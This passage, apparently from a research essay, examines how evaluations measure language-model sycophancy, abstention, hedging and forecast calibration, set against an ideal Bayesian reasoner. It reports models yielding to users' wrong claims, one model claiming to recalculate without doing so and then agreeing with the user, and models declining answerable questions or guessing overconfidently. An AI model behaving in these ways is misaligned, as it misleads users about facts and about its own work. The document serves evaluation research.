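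They try to recover the direction by comparing each answer with 50%. Sonnet gave success an average probability of about 43% and failure about 49%, so they conclude that it underestimates success. That would follow if the true chance of success averaged 50%, but the situations are invented and have no true probability. If success were 43% likely, Sonnet's estimates of success would be right and its estimates of failure would be too low.

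The same problem affects their finding about training. Chat-trained versions scored lower than their base models in all five Qwen pairs and higher in all four Llama pairs. Chat training evidently changed how much probability these models assign to the outcome in the question, but the scores don't show whether it made them more optimistic. To test for optimism, an evaluator would need to compare the models' forecasts with known success rates that the prompt doesn't mention.

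## Testing for sycophancy

In the usual test for sycophancy, an evaluator asks a model a question, has a scripted user disagree with the answer, and asks again. The score is the flip rate, the share of answers that the model changes. In a shorter version, the user states a view along with the question, and the evaluator counts how often the model adopts it. Either way, a model that never gives in gets the best possible score.

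If a sycophancy test penalizes any movement toward the user's view, an ideal reasoner would usually get less than a perfect score, because a user's claim is evidence. How far the reasoner should move depends on how sure it was beforehand and how reliable users are.

### When an ideal reasoner changes its answer

Suppose a question has four options, and the reasoner gives A a probability of 60%, B 20%, and C and D 10% each. It answers A, but the user says the answer is B. Suppose also that users are right about such questions 70% of the time, and that their errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options. The user then has a 70% chance of saying B if B is right, and a 10% chance if another option is right. Multiplying these chances by the reasoner's initial probabilities gives 0.14 for B, 0.06 for A, and 0.01 each for C and D. B's share of the total is 64%, so the reasoner should switch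 to B.

If users are right only 40% of the time, the same claim raises B to 33%. A still leads with 50%, and the reasoner should keep its answer. In general it should switch when

p_B × r > p_A × (1 − r) / (k − 1)

where p_A and p_B are its initial probabilities for the two answers, r is the share of questions that users get right, and k is the number of options. In this example the threshold is a user accuracy of 50%.

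The threshold falls as the number of options rises. With ten options and the same beliefs about A and B, the reasoner should switch if users are right more than 25% of the time, because a mistaken user would probably have picked one of the other wrong answers. The threshold rises if B is a common mistake. If half of the people who get the four-option question wrong choose B, users need to be right more than 60% of the time for the reasoner to switch.

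Even "Are you sure?" can be evidence if people tend to ask it after wrong answers. In the four-option example, the reasoner should switch from A to B if users ask it more than three times as often after wrong answers as after right ones. If they ask it equally often after both, the question shouldn't change the reasoner's beliefs.

### Tests that can only find harmful flips

Many evaluators test only questions that a model first answered correctly, and have the user suggest a wrong answer. Any change of answer is then a mistake, which makes scoring easy but hides the benefits of listening to users.

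If the reasoner has the same 60-20-10-10 beliefs on 100 questions and is calibrated, its first answer is right on 60 of them. If real users are right 70% of the time, it should adopt any option they name, even one it gave only 10%, which would raise its accuracy to 70%. But an evaluator could use only the 60 questions it got right and have the user name a wrong option each time. The reasoner can't know that this user is always wrong, so it would switch to the wrong answer on all 60 and get the worst possible score, even though the same policy would have helped it in real conversations.

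The evaluator can avoid this by also testing questions that the model got wrong, with a user who suggests the right answer, and reporting the two kinds of flip separately. The filter does suit some other purposes, such as finding the parts of the network that carry the user's opinion. For that purpose, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, kept only questions where the model was right on its own and then adopted the user's error. But an evaluator can't use such a sample to measure how often a model is sycophantic.

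### Answers that change without any pressure

Some answers change when the evaluator asks the same question again. A model that picks at random between two verdicts on a moral question will contradict itself half the time, even with no user involved. Repeated prompts measure this noise, but a flip test needs a more specific control, because a model that can see its earlier answer tends to repeat it.

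Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, built such a control for 11 frontier models. They replayed a conversation with a question, the model's answer, a line from the user and a request to answer again. For the control, they deleted only the user's line. A line's effect is how often the model changes its answer with the line, minus how often it does so without the line.

The correction is large for some models and negligible for others. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers in the control, and an ordinary flip rate would have counted all of those changes as sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed at most 1.1% of their answers on their longest problems, although two fresh attempts at the same problem would have disagreed 27% to 41% of the time.

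The result also depends on which answer the model has to defend. Huang and Zhang sometimes replayed an answer that the model rarely gave. Nine of ten models then returned to their usual answer 32 to 77 percentage points more often when the user expressed an opposing opinion, but almost anything else the user said had much the same effect. An ideal reasoner that noticed its slip would also return to its usual answer.

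### Other differences between the prompts

Evaluators can also mistake an effect of the test script for an effect of the user's opinion. SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark, reported that models give in more often when an objection comes before their answer than when it comes after (62% against 57% on mathematics questions). Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that in the milder versions of the script, the early objection named an answer while the late one only said that the model was wrong, so they added a late objection that names an answer as a control.

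Naming an answer in the user's objection raised the share of replies that matched that answer by 14 to 50 percentage points. When both the early and later objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons, and models gave in less to the early objection than to the later one.

An ideal reasoner would also react more to a named answer than to a bare objection, which gives it no reason to prefer one of the remaining options. The separate figures for harmful and helpful flips suggest that Qwen3-4B was doing something like this. It corrected 14% of its wrong answers after a bare objection and 42% when the user named an answer, while its harmful flips stayed at 1% to 2%. Qwen2.5-3B's corrections rose from 12% to 78%, but its harmful flips also rose, from 19% to 44%. Pooling the two kinds of flip would make both models look more sycophantic.

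Gupta and colleagues found that harmful flips also depend on where a formatting instruction appears, which would not affect an ideal reasoner. Benchmark prompts often include an instruction to reply with a single letter so that a program can grade the answer. Moving this instruction from the user's objection to the original question raised harmful flips by 19 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered them by 8 in Qwen3-4B on the same 36 questions, though the wording of the two instructions also differed slightly. In a cleaner test with open-ended questions, moving an instruction without rewording it lowered flips by 5 points in Llama-3.1-8B and made no real difference to Qwen3-4B. This sensitivity to an irrelevant detail is a bias, but it has little to do with pleasing the user.

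Mentioning an answer in the prompt can lower a model's accuracy, even when the user doesn't endorse it. In *Towards a Science of Evals for Sycophancy*, andrejfsantos (2025) found that a user's wrong opinion reduced the accuracy of a small Mistral model by 34 points, from 75% to 41%. Unrelated sentences containing the phrase "Answer A", such as a description of a shop with that name, reduced it by 12 points more than the same sentences without an answer letter. Subtracting those 12 points, and 1 point for the effect of the extra text, left about 22 points for the opinion itself. This estimate assumes that the effects add up, and other models may be less easily distracted.

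### Flips on questions where the model seemed certain

In the worked example, the reasoner switched partly because it was unsure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tried to separate such switches from others. They sampled each model's answer to a question 50 or 100 times and noted whether the samples all agreed. Then they had the user suggest a new option that was always wrong. They call a switch pure sycophancy if the samples had all agreed, and attribute other switches to uncertainty.

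Models flipped more often when they were unsure. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B flipped 7% of the time when its samples were unanimous and 77% when they weren't. But most models gave unanimous samples on most questions, so leaving out the uncertain questions lowered the flip rates by only 2 to 3 points. Averaged over seven models, the rates on the four sets of questions fell from 13–31% to 10–29%.

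Huang and Zhang found a similar pattern with moral questions. A fairly confident opposing opinion moved models about 40 points more on questions where their 21 sampled answers were divided than on those where all 21 agreed. But in the three models that opinions moved most, about half of the total effect came from the unanimous questions.

Uncertainty, then, probably doesn't excuse most flips. However, a model can give the same answer every time without having good reason to be certain of it. Gemma 3 27B did so on about 90% of questions in some of the sets that Guo and colleagues used, which include difficult medical diagnoses. If such unanimous answers are right only 60% of the time, an ideal reasoner with the same information should be 60% confident in them, and a user's suggestion could rightly change its mind. An evaluator should check how often the unanimous answers are correct before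 calling such flips pure sycophancy.

### Corrections and capitulations

A model that reconsiders its answers can change them as often as one that gives in to the user. Huang and Zhang could tell the two apart on their arithmetic problems. When a user disagreed fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more likely to abandon its wrong answers than its right ones, by 51 points after subtracting the control. Without pressure, 15% of its replies showed new calculations. Under most of the polite objections, 70% to 91% did, and most of those replies ended with the correct answer.

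Haiku 4.5, by contrast, was 16 percentage points more likely to abandon right answers than wrong ones. When it showed no work, it gave in 98% of the time. In one case it said it would recalculate, showed no calculation, and then gave a new, wrong result that agreed with the user.

The worked example doesn't cover Sonnet's behavior, because the reasoner in it learns only what the user thinks. A model with limited time to think may gain a lot from checking its work, and a user's doubt is a good reason to do so. A high flip rate can therefore be a merit in such a model.

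How the user disagrees also matters. When ten models were ranked by how much they yielded to an opposing opinion, the order was almost unrelated to their order when ranked by how much they yielded to a mere objection (the average correlation was −0.01). GPT-5-mini moved 38 points in response to an opinion and 5 in response to "I don't think your answer is right", while Haiku 4.5 moved 13 and 22 points respectively. Chen and colleagues found a possible reason in three smaller models, where stated opinions and "Are you sure?" acted through different parts of the network.

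### Sources with a stated accuracy

To judge whether a model's change of answer was reasonable, an evaluator needs to know how reliable the model thought the user was. One solution is to state the user's reliability as a number in the prompt. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. They took ten-option questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark that the models had answered correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer. To make the error tempting, they chose the wrong option that another model found most plausible.

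The endorsement came from the user in some prompts and from a friend, a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool in others. In a separate experiment, it came from a source with a stated accuracy of 20%, 50% or 90%, and the models followed the source more often as that accuracy increased. The models also followed experts and textbooks much more often than users. When a user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually switched to the source's. Users had slightly more influence than an unnamed friend or stranger.

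Shapira and colleagues conclude that much of what evaluators call sycophancy is a general habit of treating what the prompt contains as true. To test whether models agreed to gain approval, they told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and that the score depended solely on accuracy. The user's error had about the same influence either way, and a separate task confirmed that the models could use the information about who would see the answer. This is evidence against deliberate flattery. It doesn't rule out that models learned to agree because human raters rewarded it in training, since such a habit could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

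The researchers then compared how readily models accepted the same answer from a user and from a credible source. This time, the model had got half of the questions wrong, and on those the suggestion was correct. Opus 5 accepted 21% of the suggestions from users and 27% of those from credible sources, while Sonnet 5 accepted 78% and 98%. The rates for users alone make Opus look far less sycophantic, but Opus also accepted far fewer suggestions from credible sources.

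These rates don't show which model handled the user's suggestions better. The suggestion was right on half of the questions and the model's first answer was right on the other half, so a model that always followed the user and one that never did would both get 50% correct. To do better, a model has to accept more of the corrections than of the errors.

Attempts to reduce sycophancy made models update less on reliable sources as well as on users. When Shapira and colleagues added instructions that warned only about the user, models also became less willing to believe textbooks and experts. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in two smaller models, where the researchers also tried changing the network's internal activity directly. Removing 1,000 of the weights that supported sycophancy from each smaller model also made it accept fewer correct answers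 from reliable sources. An ideal reasoner that learned a user was unreliable would discount that user and keep trusting the textbook.

### What an ideal flip curve would add

The finding that models respond to stated accuracy shows that they adjust in the right direction, but not whether they adjust by the right amount. An evaluator could check this by plotting the model's flip rate at each level of stated accuracy next to that of an ideal reasoner with the same initial beliefs.

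For a single question, the ideal curve is a step, because the reasoner keeps its answer until the source is accurate enough and then switches. For a question with ten options, the table shows how high the ratio of its own answer's probability to the suggested answer's must be for the reasoner to keep its answer.

| Stated accuracy of the source | If its errors fall evenly on the nine wrong options | If half of its errors are the suggested answer |
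|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 9 | 2 |
| 90% | 81 | 18 |

A reasoner that assigns 60% probability to its own answer and 20% to the suggested one considers its own three times as likely. If a source's errors are spread evenly across the wrong answers, the reasoner should resist the 20% source and follow the other two. If half of the errors are the suggested answer, it should follow only the 90% source. Averaging these switches from resisting to following over all the questions gives a smooth curve. The excess over the null is the gap between this curve and the model's own flip rates.

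Because Shapira and colleagues chose the most tempting wrong answer each time, the right-hand column may be closer to the truth for their questions. Which column is used matters a lot for less accurate sources. An endorsement from a source that is right 20% of the time is weak evidence for an answer in the left-hand column but evidence against it in the right-hand column. An evaluator should therefore plot both curves and criticize the model only where it departs from both.

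The evaluator also needs to know the model's initial beliefs. The evaluator could estimate these from repeated samples or stated probabilities, after checking them against the model's accuracy on other questions.

Even without the full curve, Opus 5 seems to have resisted credible sources too much. Suppose that a textbook is right at least 90% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers. A reasoner should then reject the textbook's answer only when it considers its own more than 81 times as probable. A calibrated reasoner makes few of its errors with that much confidence, so it should accept nearly all the corrections. That alone would bring its acceptance rate close to 50%, but Opus's rate was 27%. The main defense of Opus is that in most of these prompts it had only someone's claim about what the textbook said.

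### How models weigh agreement and opposition

Researchers have already compared models with an ideal reasoner on questions with two options. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told the model whether a second, fictitious language model agreed, disagreed or gave no answer, and reported that second model's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. In half of the trials, they hid the model's own first answer from it by replacing the answer with "xx".

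Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B. The researchers read its confidence from the probabilities that it assigned to the two options, and rescaled these to match its accuracy. If the initial confidence is p and an adviser with accuracy r disagrees, an ideal reasoner's confidence in its first answer should become

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r)

If p is 75% and r is 70%, the result is 56%, so the reasoner should keep its answer. With two options the rule is simple: switch if the adviser is more accurate than you are confident. Gemma switched far more readily when its first answer was hidden:

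| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence an ideal reasoner needs to keep its answer | Confidence at which Gemma kept its answer half of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The top row is the most telling because the advice contained no information. The prompt explained that 50% was chance, yet Gemma usually gave up any answer in which it was less than 77% confident. Some of these changes would have happened without advice. The reported averages imply that Gemma changed roughly 12% of its hidden answers when the adviser gave no answer, compared with 85% when the adviser disagreed.

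Kumaran and colleagues also found that opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence by 2.58 times the ideal amount on average, while agreeing advice changed it by only 1.1 times the ideal amount. An average of ratios can be misleading because the ratio becomes very large when the ideal change is close to zero, but the thresholds in the table show the same pattern. GPT-4o and a larger Gemma model also gave opposing advice too much weight.

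When Gemma could see its first answer, it changed only 39% of its answers after the adviser disagreed, down from 85% when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence by about 21 points, even if the adviser said nothing. After the researchers allowed for this boost, opposing advice still had twice the effect it would have on an ideal reasoner. The boost and the overreaction to advice partly canceled out. Gemma's final confidence after opposing advice was 30 points too low with the answer hidden and 9 points too high with it visible.

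Ordinary sycophancy tests leave the model's answer visible, so a model that favors its own answers too much and also gives too much weight to disagreement could still have a reasonable flip rate, because the two faults offset each other. Fixing only one of them would make the flip rate worse. The adviser in this experiment was another program, which supports the view that a model that gives in to disagreement isn't always trying to please the user.

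### An ideal built from the model's own probabilities

Outside such experiments, nobody tells the model how accurate its source is, and many questions have no answer key. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, designed a test for these cases. They gave models a situation and a piece of evidence, and asked for the probability of some outcome, such as whether a negotiation would succeed or whether people in a certain country would find an action acceptable. They asked in three conditions:

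- **Abstract:** the prompt gives the evidence and no one's opinion.
- **Third party:** the prompt adds that a person with a common first name believes the outcome will occur.
- **User:** the prompt says "I believe" instead.

The shift from the abstract to the third-party condition measures the influence of anyone's opinion, and the shift from the third-party to the user condition measures the extra influence of the opinion being the user's. Atwell and colleagues express both shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), so a move from 90% to 95% counts as larger than one from 50% to 55%.

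All six models in the main comparison gave an opinion extra weight when it came from the user. The extra shift ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B, enough to raise an estimate of 50% to 52% and 76% respectively. For GPT-4o-mini, about four fifths of the total shift also occurred when the opinion came from a third party, so a test without the third-party condition would have exaggerated its favoritism toward the user about fivefold. Llama 3.2 3B was almost unaffected by the third party's opinion, so essentially all of its shift was due to the opinion being the user's.

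The third condition is a valuable control, but it doesn't settle whether the extra weight is a mistake. A user describing a situation may know more about it than a stranger whose opinion is reported secondhand. To rule out this explanation, the evaluator would have to make the user and the stranger equally reliable.

BASIL also includes an ideal posterior. Like Imran and colleagues, the researchers checked whether each model's probabilities were consistent with each other. They applied Bayes' rule to the model's answers to separate prompts to calculate the probability it should give after seeing the evidence, and compared this with the probability it gave. For example, a model that gives the outcome a prior of 50%, and the evidence a probability of 60% if the outcome occurs and 20% if it doesn't, should raise its probability for the outcome to 75% after seeing the evidence.

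This calculation leaves out the user's opinion. Atwell and colleagues say that a rational agent should treat the opinion as evidence, but they compare the model's answer after the user gives an opinion with the same posterior they use when there is none. If a model starts at the ideal 75% and moves to 78% because the user agrees, its error increases by 3 points, even if the user's opinion justified exactly that change.

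The inputs may also be noisy or inconsistent, and Bayes' rule can magnify small errors in them. Suppose the prior is 50%, and the evidence has a probability of 10% if the outcome occurs and 5% if it doesn't. The posterior is 67%. If the model's estimate of the 5% figure is 2%, the posterior rises to 83%, and if it is 10%, the posterior falls to 50%. In the main version of the test, the models' answers were typically 20 to 45 points from the supposed ideal before anyone had stated an opinion. Adding the user's opinion changed that distance by at most 6 points in either direction. With so much error in the baseline, the posterior is a poor guide to how much a model should have changed its answer.

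Atwell and colleagues report that sycophancy increased the error when a model's estimate was already too high and usually reduced it when the estimate was too low. The first finding was inevitable because they selected cases in which the estimate was above the ideal and then rose, which always increases the error.

The researchers also trained Llama 3.2 1B to give answers consistent with its own probabilities. One method nearly stopped the model from favoring the user, reducing the extra shift for the user from 1.16 to 0.12, but it also made the model easier for a third party to sway, raising that shift from about zero to 0.66.

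### What no ideal reasoner would do

If the reasoner's goal is accuracy, some behavior is sycophantic however reliable an evaluator assumes users are. One example is giving the user more weight than an equally reliable source. Comparisons between users and third parties in BASIL and in Shapira and colleagues' study suggest that models do this, but neither study made the two sources equally reliable. A better test would state the same track record for both, have them support different answers, and then swap the answers. Over many questions, an ideal reasoner would favor neither source, so a consistent preference for the user would be hard to defend.

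Unfounded praise is another form of sycophancy. An evaluator can show a model the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and ask for a grade each time. If the evaluator assigns essays to the user or the stranger at random, the stated author is no evidence of quality. A considerate reasoner might word its criticism more gently for the author, but it should give the same grade. Flip rates can't replace this test, because Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that flattering feedback and factual deference share a mechanism.

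Finally, an ideal reasoner would not yield to repetition that adds no evidence. After the user in the worked example who is right 40% of the time says B once, A leads B by 50% to 33%. If the user says B again, the probabilities should stay the same, because someone who believes B would repeat it whether or not it was true. A model that treated the second statement as an independent opinion would put B ahead by 50% to 38% and give in.

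A user who repeats a claim after the model has explained its reasoning is more likely to be right if mistaken users usually back down after a good explanation. The evaluator should therefore have the user repeat the claim before the model has given any reasons. The evaluator should also run a control with the same number of rounds and no claim, because a model that randomly changes 5% of its answers each round would change 23% of them at least once in five rounds anyway.

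## Testing for hedging and abstention

Evaluators say a model hedges when it words an answer cautiously, declines to answer, or keeps its forecasts close to 50%. An ideal reasoner would sometimes do each of these, but for different reasons, so each behavior needs its own null score. The reasoning behind refusing a request that might be harmful is much the same as for declining a question, except that it is harder to agree on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be.

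### When an ideal reasoner declines to answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs t / (1 − t) points, and declining earns nothing. An agent with confidence p in its best answer can expect to earn

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

points by giving it. This is positive only if p is greater than t, so the agent should answer when its confidence exceeds t and otherwise decline. If t is 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An agent that is 70% confident would lose 0.2 points on average by answering.

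If this agent gets 100 questions on which its confidence ranges evenly from 50% to 100%, it declines the 50 on which it is less than 75% confident. Its average confidence on those is 62.5%, so it would have got about 31 of them right. An evaluator who counted those 31 as needless hedges would report a bias the agent doesn't have. The agent scores about 25 points by declining half the questions. If it had answered them all, it would have got 75 right and 25 wrong and scored zero, the same as if it had declined them all.

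Some metrics count such abstentions as errors, regardless of why the model declined. For some of its baseline methods, *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) picks the confidence threshold that minimizes the number of wrong answers plus the number of abstentions on questions the model would have got right. Counting both kinds of error equally amounts to a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer and a threshold of 50%. By this measure, the agent above would have made 31 errors by declining and avoided only 19. This weighting may suit a trivia app, but not users who lose three times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one.

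To test for needless abstention, the evaluator can repeat the questions the model declined, tell it to guess, and compare its hit rate with t instead of zero. A hit rate above t shows that the model declined too much. A hit rate below t is weaker evidence that it didn't, because the model could still have had good reason to be confident on some of the questions.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

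If wrong answers carry no penalty, t is zero and an ideal reasoner never abstains, however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues use this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why models keep making things up.

The first part of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They show that this should produce errors even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern a model could learn. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

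The second part explains why later training doesn't remove these errors. Developers want their models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for it and one gave partial credit. On a test that gives no credit, a model that always guesses will beat an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks penalize errors and state the penalty in the prompt.

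A later paper with the same argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. The o4-mini model got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer the other 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the other 63.2%. The o4-mini model is better by accuracy, but if each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 1 point, it would score about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

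GPT-5-mini's abstentions are easy to defend. Under instructions never to abstain, its accuracy rose only to 21.8%, which suggests that it could have answered about 9% of the declined questions correctly. Answering them all would raise its score only if each error lost it less than about a tenth of a point. If anything, GPT-5-mini declined too few questions, since only 43% of the answers it gave when allowed to abstain were right.

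Another experiment in the paper tested whether grading affects which models developers would prefer. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini, so developers who care about accuracy would reject the method. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 point, the same method raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 points per question and also raised the other three models' scores.

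Without this method, all four models scored below zero when the stated threshold was 75% or 90%, so they would have done better by declining every question. An ideal reasoner that knows its own chances can't average less than zero, because it can always decline. But SimpleQA's filter, which favors questions that earlier OpenAI models got wrong, can push even a calibrated agent below zero. With the 63% hit rate from the earlier example, an agent whose confidence is just over the 75% threshold would lose almost half a point per answer. The four models probably share only some of those earlier errors, so they do seem overconfident, though less than a comparison with zero suggests.

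### Do models follow a stated threshold?

A model can decline many questions without weighing its confidence against the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions with a stated threshold. At a 75% threshold, the models declined 20% of questions on average. After Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

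If an agent's beliefs are fixed and it declines a question when it needs 50% confidence to answer, it should also decline when it needs 90%. One model broke this rule on 40% of questions. Some of these violations could be noise, since a model's confidence may vary a little from prompt to prompt.

Noise is a less plausible explanation for the results of Moon's other test, in which the models were told how likely a given answer was to be correct and only had to decide whether to give it by comparing that probability with a threshold. They scored an average of 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. An agent that followed the threshold with considerable hesitation would score about 0.22.

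Even so, many of the abstentions were appropriate. When forced to answer, the models were right on only 35% to 61% of the questions, so an ideal reasoner with the same knowledge would also have declined many of them at a threshold of 75%. An evaluator who looked only at the abstention rate would not notice that the models abstained for the wrong reason.

Larger models respond more to the threshold but can still be far from the ideal. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to abstain on four-option questions if their confidence was below a stated level. Moon reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items when that level was 10%. An ideal reasoner would never abstain at that level, because the best of four options always has at least a 25% chance of being correct. The one defense of this behavior is that the prompt described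 abstaining as asking an oracle for advice, and an agent that mainly wanted the right answer might ask regardless of the threshold. The same prompt had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers had to try 20 other wordings.

Evaluators can also compare a model's decisions with its stated confidence, as *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) does. This separates two faults that look the same in the final score. Suppose a model should answer only when its confidence is at least 75%. A model that claims 95% confidence in everything and answers everything is following the rule but is overconfident. One that reports 60% confidence and answers anyway has failed to act on its stated confidence. A model that declines more often than its confidence warrants may just prefer safe outcomes to gambles.

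### Cautious wording on answers that prove right

A calibrated agent that says "probably" when it is 70% confident will be right on most of the answers it hedges. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions, with its confidence spread evenly from 50% to 100%, and hedges whenever it is less than 90% sure. It hedges 80 answers, and 56 of those are right. About three quarters of its 75 right answers therefore carry a hedge that looks unnecessary in hindsight.

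Counting hedges is no better. An audit task in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) is designed to find models that state disputed claims as settled facts, and it scores a response as unhedged if it contains no hedging words. This can detect a missing hedge, but a long and otherwise dogmatic answer would pass if it contained a single "may".

A fairer test compares how sure an answer sounds to readers with how often such answers are right. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) paid people to rate how confident thousands of model-written phrases sounded, then trained a small program to predict the ratings of new answers. For GPT-5-mini, the calibration error of its wording was 48 points on SimpleQA and 25 points on an easier set of questions. Telling the model to hedge when uncertain reduced these errors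 to 34 and 21 points. Excessive caution can hardly explain the SimpleQA result, since the model gets only about a fifth of those questions right.

Readers disagree about what hedges mean, which limits how precise such a test can be. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that a phrase might express. The average range for English phrases was 23 points wide. Phrases meant to express high confidence sounded less sure to Japanese speakers than to speakers of the other six languages. A model whose wording sounds 10 points too cautious to one reader may therefore sound about right to another. The wording was still worth measuring because, on multiple-choice questions, it was better calibrated than the models' stated percentages, although less well calibrated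 than the probabilities they internally assigned to the options.

Other researchers compare a model's wording with its internal confidence instead of its accuracy. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) explains that this tests something different. A model that is sincerely sure of a falsehood should sound sure by this standard, though it will mislead its readers. The score for a sentence is

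1 − |d − c|

where d is how decisive the sentence sounds and c is the model's internal confidence, both from 0 to 1. Researchers then average the scores so that every level of confidence counts equally.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that the best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and treats 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. That is correct for a model that always sounds certain, because it will be off by 50 points on average. But a model that always sounded 50% sure would be off by only 25 points and score 0.75, above the best models' typical range, even though its wording would not show readers which answers it was more confident in. An evaluator should therefore also check whether the wording changes when the confidence does.

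Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, report decisiveness and accuracy side by side. These are the figures for the reasoning model QwQ-32B:

| Questions | Decisiveness of wording | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 75% | 87% |
| Legal reasoning | 62% | 82% |
| Graduate-level science | 68% | 47% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 55% | 11% |

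QwQ sounded too cautious on the questions it was good at and far too sure on the hardest ones. Its accuracy varied by 76 points, but the confidence expressed in its wording varied by only 21, which is the hard-easy effect in words instead of numbers. The comparison is rough, because the researchers rated the steps of the model's reasoning, and a model can be rightly sure of most steps and still reach a wrong answer. The filter on Humanity's Last Exam also accounts for some of the gap between confidence and accuracy there. Internal confidence wouldn't settle the matter either, because three ways of estimating it for that exam gave 61%, 70% and 82%.

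### Forecasts that stay close to 50%

A forecast of 55% isn't a hedge if the forecaster knows little, so the evaluator has to check whether the forecasts are calibrated. But an average of several forecasts can be too close to 50% even if each one is calibrated.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two analysts each receive an independent signal that is right 70% of the time. If both signals are positive, both analysts forecast 70%, so their average is also 70%. Someone who knew both signals would multiply the odds, 7 to 3 and 7 to 3, to get 49 to 9, which is a probability of 84%. If the signals conflict, the average is 50%, which is correct. So the average is never too extreme and often too close to 50%, although neither analyst hedged. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proved that, apart from trivial cases, any weighted average of two or more distinct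 calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated.

The usual remedy is to push the average away from 50% by multiplying its log-odds by some factor. The right factor in this example is 2, but it is smaller if the analysts share information. Suppose there are three signals, and each analyst sees one of their own plus one that they both see. If all three signals point to yes, both analysts forecast 84%, and the correct answer is 93%. The factor is now 1.5, because the average reflects two signals' worth of evidence and there are three. If the analysts see exactly the same signals, the factor is 1, so the average needs no correction.

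Repeated samples from one model are close to this last case. They come from the same training and prompt and differ mostly by chance, so ten samples that all give 70% are not ten independent pieces of evidence. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that when calibrated forecasts are averaged, the average is underconfident in proportion to how much they disagree, and near-identical samples hardly disagree. When random error makes samples vary a lot, each one is likely to be overconfident. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that averaging can improve calibration in that case.

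Results with language models are mixed. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) multiplied the log-odds of averaged forecasts by √3, which would turn 70% into 81%. This slightly raised their average squared error, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that the same kind of correction brought a system that averages ten forecasts per question up to the level of expert human forecasters. An evaluator therefore can't assume that averaged forecasts are too close to 50%, and should estimate the multiplier from a separate set of questions.

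Combining different models is more like combining different analysts. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) compared forecasts from pairs of weaker models with recalibrated forecasts from single models. The best recalibrated model equaled or beat the best pair in only 2 of 16 comparisons. The pairs probably did better because each model had information the other lacked, which recalibrating a single model can't add.

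### Refusing requests that might be harmful

An agent that can't tell for certain whether a request is harmful should refuse if the expected cost of helping is higher than the expected cost of refusing. If C_help is the cost of helping with a harmful request and C_refuse is the cost of refusing a harmless one, it should refuse when the probability of harm is above

C_refuse / (C_refuse + C_help)

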